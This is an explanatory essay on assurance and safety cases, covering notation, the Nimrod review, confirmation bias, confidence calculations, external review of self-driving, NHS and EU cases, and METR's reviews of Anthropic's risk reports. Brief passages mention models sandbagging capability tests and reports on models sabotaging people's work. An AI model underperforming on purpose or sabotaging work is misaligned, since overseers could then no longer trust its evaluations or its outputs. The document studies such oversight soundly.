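Long cases are hard to follow in ordinary prose. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Engineers therefore often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), uses fewer types of element.

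| What the author needs to express | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that is true or false | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| How lower claims or evidence support a higher claim | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| A test result, analysis or record | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| The setting in which a claim applies | Context (rounded box) | Part of the claim, or a note |
| Something taken as true without proof | Assumption (oval marked A) | A side-claim, or part of the argument |
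| Why a step or a threshold is reasonable | Justification (oval marked J) | Part of the argument |

In GSN, an arrow with a filled head means "supported by", and one with a hollow head means "in the context of". A small hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning its support is still missing. A GSN author can connect a goal to its evidence without a strategy. CAE normally puts an argument between a claim and its evidence, which gives the author an obvious place to write Toulmin's warrant.

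### A small case for an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, list six steps for building an assurance case. Here they are for a pump's overdose alarm, with invented details:

1. **Identify the claim.** "If the pump runs too fast, its alarm brings a nurse before the patient receives a harmful dose."
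2. **Define the basis of the claim.** This is the context. The pump uses version 3 of its software and gives painkillers to adults on hospital wards. "Too fast" means 20% to 100% above the programmed rate, and doctors have established that five minutes at such a rate is harmless.
3. **Choose a strategy.** The authors split the five minutes into the time the pump needs to sound the alarm and the time a nurse needs to respond.
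4. **Define the basis of the strategy.** The authors assume that a nurse is always within earshot.
5. **Work out the strategy.** It produces two sub-claims. The pump sounds the alarm within one minute, and a nurse who hears it stops the pump within three more.
6. **Attach the evidence.** For the first sub-claim, engineers made the pump run too fast in 600 bench tests, and the alarm sounded within a minute every time. For the second, the hospital held 80 unannounced drills, in which the slowest nurse took 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

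A reviewer now points out that the same processor controls the motor and the alarm, so if it freezes, the pump might run too fast without an alarm. None of the 600 tests included a freeze. This objection is an undercutting defeater, because the claim could still be true but the tests no longer support it well enough. A report of a pump that ran too fast for ten minutes without an alarm would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be evidence that the claim is false.

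The engineers answer that a separate circuit stops the motor and sounds its own buzzer if the processor sends no signal for two seconds. They froze the processor 100 times, and the circuit worked each time. The reviewer can accept this or ask further questions, such as whether the circuit shares a battery with the processor. If the engineers had no good answer, the manufacturer would have to redesign the pump, narrow the claim or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

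Even a sound assurance case covers only its own claim. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5, the pump runs as programmed and the alarm does not sound, while the patient receives ten times the intended dose. Someone told only that "the overdose alarm has an assurance case" could easily expect the case to cover this error.

### What changes for AI systems

The pump's engineers wrote a specification and built the pump to meet it. AI developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, according to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case for an AI system can use.

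For an AI system that summarises patients' records for doctors, an absolute claim would be that it is acceptably safe for this purpose. A marginal claim would be that it makes serious errors no more often than the junior doctors who wrote the summaries before. A constrained claim would apply only within limits, such as when the records are typed and in English. A capability-limited claim would be that the system cannot change a prescription. For this last type, it matters whether the model lacks the ability or an outside control blocks it, because someone can switch off a control.

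Developers can argue that several safeguards together are sufficient, that the system is no worse than a comparator, that its estimated risk is below a threshold, or that they found and fixed the cause of an earlier failure. They can also argue that the system follows their safety framework and that no system that follows it poses an unacceptable risk. The Illinois audit can support the first of these two claims, but the second is usually more doubtful.

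Lee and colleagues list seven types of evidence: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems or people, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, records from real use, and studies of the model's internal workings. These types can overlap, and most assurance cases will need several.

Testing is harder when there is no agreed set of right answers (ground truth). Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who independently score companies' bids for contracts. Since no bid has a provably correct score, the assurance case claimed only that a human and an AI are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two humans. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency was 3.0% between two humans and 2.8% between a human and the AI.

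That is weak evidence for such a broad claim, although the trial also measured fairness and the quality of the reasons given. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the difference is less than half a bid. Two reviewers can also agree on a wrong score. And an AI with an inconsistency of 4.5% would have met the paper's 5% acceptance threshold despite being less consistent than the humans.

An assurance case can also become outdated when a model changes after approval. A hospital that builds its record summariser on another company's model may not know when that company updates it, and the tests in the case would then apply to a model that is no longer running. Lee and colleagues recommend writing claims for a specific version, repeating the tests after each update, and linking claims to measurements from live use, with limits that trigger a new review. At most 10% of the 112 studies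 connected claims to monitoring after release. Many also relied on a "no worse than" comparison without showing that the comparator was safe.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, he found that the aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

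Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reports that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled. These included the risk that proved fatal, in a compartment where fuel ran close to very hot pipes and there was no fire suppression system.

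Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote very long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some GSN diagrams were yards long, and he warns that such complexity gives false comfort. Auditors tended to check process rather than substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an earlier inquiry into a rail crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

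Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended short, plain documents, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and he wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming the equipment was safe. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). Britain's Military Aviation Authority now includes a chapter on the pitfalls of the Nimrod case and similar ones in its safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*.

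These reforms would probably have helped the Nimrod, because the crews and engineers knew how the aircraft behaved in service. But staff writing a short in-house document can also start from the belief that the system is safe.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and to give it more weight. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe. In the pump example, an engineer who wanted to show that the alarm works might run 600 tests of the faults it was designed for, while one who wanted to make it fail would be more likely to think of freezing the processor.

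Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases against some other criticisms, accept that this criticism is credible. Leveson has also suggested that regulators can adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes*, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. He has a point, because anyone who checks a friendly company's evidence can become too sympathetic, with or without a safety case. However, people who review safety cases are still prone to the bias.

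One remedy is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use a measure based on this ratio:

probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Suppose a good alarm has a 99% chance of passing a series of tests. If the tests cover only easy faults, a bad alarm might pass 90% of the time, so a good alarm is only 1.1 times as likely to pass as a bad one. If the tests are hard and a bad alarm would pass only 5% of the time, a good alarm is about 20 times as likely to pass. The manufacturer can report a perfect result in both cases, but only the result from the hard tests should change a sceptic's mind much.

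Bloomfield and Rushby's wider method, Assurance 2.0, requires assessors to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound. They then look for defeaters and must either defeat each one or show that the doubt it leaves poses negligible risk. Only then may they put numbers on their confidence. They should stop when no credible new information would change the assessment. This condition is very hard to meet for AI, since developers often discover new behaviour after release.

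Defeaters are less useful if the people who write the case choose them all, because they can pick ten weak ones and answer every one. The safety researcher Tim Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave cites, warns that a case needs one person skilled enough to develop it and another skilled enough to challenge it, and that the second is too often missing. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence and no stake in approval is the most direct protection against confirmation bias. The reviewer also needs enough time, which is expensive for a 500-page case.

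### Why confidence can't simply be multiplied

A regulator who has to approve or reject a system might like a single number for the confidence that an assurance case justifies. An obvious method is to estimate confidence in the lowest claims and multiply upwards. Suppose the top claim depends on five sub-claims, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If they are independent and all of them have to be true, the assessor's confidence that they all hold is:

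0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

If each sub-claim in turn depends on five claims at 95%, there are 25 such claims, and the result falls to about 28%. A more detailed argument can therefore score worse than a vague one, even if the extra detail makes the system easier to check.

Multiplication also assumes that the reasons for doubt are unrelated. If all five sub-claims could fail only because of the same faulty sensor, they are either all true or all false, and the combined confidence is 95%. At the other extreme, at most one sub-claim can be false. The five doubts of 5% then add up to 25%, which leaves 75% confidence. The combined confidence can't be lower than this, so an assessor can use this "sum of doubts" method without knowing how the sub-claims are related.

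It matters even more whether the claim needs every sub-claim or only one. Five separate alarms might each be enough to warn the nurse, in which case more of them should increase confidence:

| How the five sub-claims support the claim | Independent | Same cause of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All five must be true | 77% | 95% |
| Any one is enough | 99.99997% | 95% |

The 99.99997% figure is the most dangerous in the table because it assumes that the five alarms are independent. Alarms that share a power supply are not independent, and an assessor who missed this would be almost certain of a claim that deserves only 95% confidence. All four figures also assume that the argument is sound, so an assessor who doubts the warrant should lower them all.

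Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts but no longer recommend them for general use. Both methods give very low figures near the top of the tree and take little account of the argument's content. Their new method uses different calculations depending on how the sub-claims support the claim.

Graydon and Holloway doubt that such calculations are ready for decisions about safety. They examined twelve proposed techniques and found counterexamples to nine, in which the technique gave an implausible result. Most of the proposers had supported their technique only with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Some techniques average the confidence in different sub-claims, which can give the wrong answer. If the pump certainly detects excess flow (100%) but its loudspeaker is certainly disconnected (0%), an equally weighted average gives 50% confidence that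 the alarm will warn a nurse, when the correct figure is zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also concede that before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers relied on overconfident numbers while engineers had serious concerns that they had not quantified. They show that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is an improvement, but it does not show that assessors who use the method make better decisions, and Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. For now, the numbers seem most useful for comparing parts of one case, such as to find the sub-claim where another test would help most.

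### Can language models review assurance cases?

Language models might speed up independent review. Yu and colleagues had four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four human-written assurance cases against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether the argument can be followed, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and clear, and whether it withstands criticism. They used three types of prompt and ran each combination of model, case, criterion and prompt type five times, which produced 960 reviews.

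One of the authors then scored every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the averages over all three:

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with detailed steps and an example review |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 |

Better prompts helped every model, but mostly by making the reviews more informative. Even with the best prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored only about 3 for usefulness on three of the four criteria. The models also rated the assurance cases, and their agreement was close to chance, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

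One of the cases, for an infusion pump, had two goals mistakenly labelled G3, one on giving too much of the drug and one on giving too little. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first had no support and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini reported that both goals lacked support, although the second had plenty. All four models sometimes missed unsupported goals, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to find gaps.

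Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now. Some of the weaknesses also came from the experiment's design. The models saw only the text of each case, not the documents behind it, and often flagged material they had not received. Nobody had a complete list of the flaws in each case, so the scores measure one expert's opinion of each review, not how many flaws the model found. Planting known flaws in the cases and counting how many each model detects would be a better test.

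More recent research focuses on defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage them, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers how to automatically score defeaters written by language models. Language models may be better suited to finding possible defeaters than to approving a case, because a person can discard a bad suggestion fairly easily, whereas a wrong approval might go unnoticed.

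### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

No controlled study seems to have tested whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson claims that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Comparing industries gives weak evidence, because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without a safety case, and governments may require safety cases where the risks are highest.

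The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not how often this happens or how many accidents other safety cases have prevented. As Habli and colleagues point out, one could ask of any safety activity whether it works and is worth its cost, and for most the answer is unknown. Researchers could at least test whether an assurance case helps reviewers find faults. They could plant the same faults in two sets of engineering documents, add an assurance case to one set, and compare how many faults independent reviewers find in each set in the same number of hours.

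## Where are assurance cases already reviewed by outsiders?

Outsiders already review assurance cases for self-driving vehicles, health software in England and frontier AI, though how much they can see and what they can stop vary a lot.

### Self-driving vehicles

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The company writes a safety case whose top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe in stated conditions, such as on certain motorways in dry weather. Much of the standard consists of lists of topics, and the company has to explain how its case covers each one or, for some entries, why it doesn't apply. The lists can help a company find gaps in its case. For example, it might have tested its car around thousands of pedestrians but never thought about people in wheelchairs.

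The standard sets no pass mark for driving, such as a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, so the company decides what "acceptably safe" means and defends that choice in the case. An assessor can object that the argument omits a hazard or that the evidence is too weak for the claim.

UL 4600 also requires companies to attach measurements to claims. If the case relies on the car detecting cyclists at 50 metres, the company has to track how often it does so on real roads. A month of poor results then counts as evidence against the claim, and the company has to revisit the argument.

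Under UL 4600, the company first checks its own safety case against the standard, and an independent assessor then reviews it. The assessor may work for the same company if the job is separate enough from the engineering team, so "independently assessed" doesn't always mean assessed by a third party. After a bad assessment, the company can't truthfully claim to conform to UL 4600, but its vehicles can still drive wherever the law allows. In January 2025 the US road safety regulator proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would submit independent assessments of their safety cases.

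The self-driving truck company Aurora published the framework of its assurance case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Outsiders can criticise this structure, but the framework doesn't include the test results needed to check whether the claims are true.

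In April 2025 Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for driverless trips between Dallas and Houston, and it soon began them. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora maintained that the truck did not need one. The request had a more visible effect than most reviews of safety cases do, because Aurora depends on PACCAR for trucks, but it was not itself a review.

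Motional, which develops robotaxis, hired the German testing firm TÜV SÜD to assess its technology before driverless tests in Las Vegas, and announced in 2021 that the firm had approved the tests. This assessment was more independent than a company's own announcement, but the public learned little of the reasoning behind the approval.

### Health software in England

The NHS in England has two mandatory safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software, such as a hospital. The manufacturer and the user organisation must each keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. The top claim in both reports is that the remaining risk to patients is acceptable.

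Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. One hazard is that the tool leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. The log would record what could cause this, what could happen to the patient, how severe and likely the harm is, and what reduces the risk. The manufacturer might have the tool highlight every mention of a drug and require the doctor to approve the note. The manufacturer would then estimate the remaining risk and give its evidence.

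The safety case report sets out the argument that all these risks together are acceptable. That argument is only as sound as the assumptions behind the log. If the main safeguard is that doctors check each note, the hospital needs to know how often doctors with ten minutes per patient notice that an allergy is missing from a note. The manufacturer can't measure this in its own laboratory, so the hospital has good reason to write a second case.

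Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The manufacturer's officer approves the manufacturer's report. The hospital's officer reviews that report as an outsider, checks whether it fits the hospital's wards and staff, and takes responsibility for the hospital's own report. If the hospital's officer refuses to approve the case, the hospital should not start using the software. However, each officer usually works for or is paid by the organisation whose report they approve, and no national body routinely examines every case before the software reaches patients.

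The two standards cover a symptom-checking chatbot on a GP practice's website but not ChatGPT on a patient's own phone, even if the patient asks it the same questions, because no NHS body provides it. They also cover AI note-taking tools, as NHS England confirmed in guidance in April 2025. Some of these tools are also medical devices, which have separate legal requirements. In June 2025, NHS England warned that non-compliant note-taking tools were already in use.

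Compliance with the two standards seems poor more widely. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to NHS organisations and reported in 2025 that most of the digital tools in use lacked full assurance under both standards. Without the required documents, a hospital can't show why it believed a tool was safe, though the tool isn't necessarily dangerous. NHS England has been reviewing the standards, whose 2018 editions predate today's chatbots.

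### The inability argument

In 2024, researchers mostly wrote proposals and templates for frontier AI safety cases, because no developer had yet published a full one. Buhl and colleagues proposed types of argument, including the "inability" argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Goemans and colleagues then wrote a template for safety cases about cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues explain that this template made tests of the model's capabilities a central part of the case.

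Here is how such an argument might work for the claim that releasing a model would not noticeably increase ransomware attacks on hospitals. The details are invented:

1. **Describe how the harm would happen.** The developer's main worry is an amateur who uses the model to break into a hospital's network.
2. **Find a step the attacker can't do alone.** The amateur can buy ransomware but doesn't know how to take control of the network's main server. If the model can't help with that, the attack fails.
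3. **Turn the step into a test.** Engineers build a simulated network that is easier to break into than a hospital's. A model that fails on the easy network should also fail on the real one.
4. **Give the model a fair chance.** Testers switch off its safeguards, give it good tools and let it retry, because a low score might otherwise reflect bad prompts.
5. **Draw the conclusion.** The model fails all 60 attempts, so the developer concludes that it can't give the attacker the missing help.

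The argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to show that its filters work or that its users are honest. But if the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 60 attempts is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This is still 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the test can't confidently rule out a success rate of nearly one in twenty, which would be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

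A reviewer could also ask whether step 1 left out more skilled attackers, or whether better tools will appear after release. The model might also do badly on the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Once a model passes the tests, the argument no longer works, and the developer needs harder tests or a different argument.

### What the EU code asks developers to justify

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, brings something close to a safety case into regulation. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

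Before releasing such a model, a signatory must decide whether its systemic risks are acceptable. It sets its own criteria, including levels of risk that it defines in advance and a safety margin for errors in the tests. It then sends the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the ransomware example, one condition might be a new tool that lets the model succeed on the simulated network.

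The code doesn't require a formal notation, but a developer would struggle to write this justification without claims and evidence. In many cases, the developer must also have independent evaluators test the model. These evaluators don't necessarily review the justification, which is the AI Office's job. The AI Office can ask for more information, and under the AI Act the Commission can evaluate the model, require changes or fine the provider. The Commission therefore has much more power than a UL 4600 assessor. However, the full report goes to the AI Office and not to the public, so outsiders may never learn how convincing the argument was.

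### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its arguments in more detail. In October 2025, it released a pilot report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work in ways that lead to catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). The company described outside review as a trial of a possible future accountability process. It gave redacted and unredacted drafts to the evaluation group METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also saw the unredacted version of a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

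These reports now come out every three to six months. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, is structured like a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which addresses concerns about sandbagging. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models. Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong. Reviewers can accept one claim and dispute another, and a section on limitations suggests some points they could challenge first.

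No outside standard specifies what these reports must contain or how low the risk must be. Anthropic follows its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Outsiders do not automatically review every section. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

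In its review of the February 2026 report, METR rejected Anthropic's case but accepted its conclusion that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. The case was largely an inability argument, and its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model.

METR (2026) found that the survey supported very little. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing made good answers less likely, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". Anthropic had also focused its argument on full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

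METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A reader who saw only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have misjudged Anthropic's argument. METR also prepared an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, so the criticism probably had some effect.

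The reviews also differ in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review for METR as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

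### What METR could see in autumn 2026

METR's next review went much further. It covered the August report's section on automated research and development. METR published it on 5 November with a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

Anthropic's August report rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "low". The company had become less confident in this assessment because its best tests based on individual tasks had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models already score near the maximum on a saturated test, so the test can no longer support an inability argument. The speed of the company's research therefore became more important evidence.

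METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined records on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw training metrics, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage from METR in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Scores for unreleased models matter because these models can already be helping with research while outsiders are still testing their predecessors.

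METR also received the private version of the August report. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests. It also says METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR's access had limits. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the change doesn't show that the answer was embarrassing, but outsiders can no longer learn the answer from the assessment. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without this conflict checked that person's work.

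### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that the company redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

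According to METR, the company said it made the redactions because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since competitors could use a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

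METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent deletion because readers know where the gaps are. They still can't tell whether another evaluator would have interpreted the hidden evidence the same way, and METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

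### Did the August report understate the acceleration?

METR criticised how the report described the acceleration to the public. The company had written publicly that its research was significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private text was less definite. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

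METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". METR is right. The public wording matched the company's best guess, but nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and readers did not learn that the company thought the true figure might be higher.

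METR's broader assessment produced several other figures, which are easy to mix up:

| What METR estimated or reported | Figure |
|---|---|
| Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth since October 2025 in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
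| The same growth under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The growth rate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| How much faster staff felt they worked with the best internal model | About 12 times |

The last figure comes from informal emoji polls of staff, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster still has to wait for the computers to run them. The 1.4 is harder to dismiss. METR suggested it could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

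The overall estimate of 2 also isn't quite the same as the quantity in the August report. Anthropic had compared its research with how fast it would be going without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described it, whereas METR compared it with an earlier period. METR guessed that about 80% of the increase came from AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. On that simple reckoning, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast:

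2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

This calculation is very rough and ignores any help that AI gave in the earlier period. It also doesn't excuse the August wording, because the private report had already acknowledged that the factor might exceed 2. But it shows why nobody can properly review a claim such as "not yet by a factor of 2" unless the comparison is stated.

### What followed from the review

The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), to meet it the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from, for example, more computing power.

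METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models the report covered, those of 15 July, was low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence, went further and wrote that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold.

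On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing doesn't establish that METR's review caused the decision, and Anthropic had already said in an earlier version of the filing that it might meet the threshold imminently.

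METR had no power to require any of this. It could only publish its disagreement, with the strongest evidence removed, whereas a hospital's clinical safety officer can refuse to approve a tool and the European Commission can fine a provider. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might let lawmakers read the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

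## How do the parts of an audit correspond to the parts of an assurance case?

Most parts of an audit have a counterpart in an assurance case, because both are ways to decide whether evidence supports a statement about a system. But an auditor normally starts from criteria that somebody has already chosen, while whoever writes an assurance case has to argue for the criteria it uses. An audit report also contains much less of the reasoning than an assurance case does.

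### The parts side by side

This table uses an invented audit of the helpline chatbot:

| In an audit | In an assurance case | For the helpline chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Management's assertion | Claim | "From January to March, at least 99% of adults in Britain who mentioned self-harm got a helpline number" |
| Criteria | Sub-claims that must hold | The number works, and it appears in the first reply |
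| Scope | Context and assumptions | The phone app, in English, with that period's filter settings |
| Sufficient and appropriate evidence | Evidence | 2,000 graded conversations and a log of filter changes |
| Working papers | Argument | Why those conversations resemble what distressed people write |
| Materiality | Tolerated failure rate | Up to 1% of replies may lack the number |
| Finding | Defeater | The filter was off for three days in February |
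| Opinion | Conclusion | The assertion holds "except for" those three days |

An audit's assertion best matches an assurance case's claim in an attestation engagement, where the company has measured its own chatbot and the auditor checks the result. A direct engagement may have no assertion. Brown points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that some assertions, such as "the system is fair", are too vague to audit.

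Criteria work like sub-claims because the assertion is supposed to be true if the chatbot meets all of them. Whoever writes an assurance case has to show that the sub-claims are enough. Auditors have a similar duty because the IAASB requires criteria to be complete, which means leaving out nothing that could reasonably affect users' decisions. But auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if these come from a law, or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. They have to assess the suitability of criteria written for a single audit themselves, and Brown reports that most AI criteria are still of this kind.

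An audit's scope covers most of what an assurance case lists as context, but the audit's assumptions are easier to overlook. For example, auditors must ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. Much of the audit may depend on that statement being true. An assurance case would list this as an assumption, which a reviewer could challenge.

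Audits and assurance cases correspond most closely in their use of evidence. An auditor must consider all relevant evidence, whether it supports or contradicts the company's result, and a good assurance case requires the same.

Working papers correspond less closely to the argument. The IAASB wants them to let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand the tests, the results and the main judgements. They must also record how the auditor dealt with any information that conflicts with the final conclusion on an important matter. However, auditors usually organise their papers by the work they did, not by the steps of the argument. A file could show in detail how the team graded 2,000 invented conversations without explaining why the results are good evidence about real ones.

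A tolerated failure rate limits how often the chatbot may fail, while materiality limits how inaccurate the company's report of those failures may be. If the company reports that 0.5% of replies lacked the number when the true figure is 0.9%, the chatbot is still within its 1% limit, but a regulator might consider the error material because the company reported little more than half of the failures.

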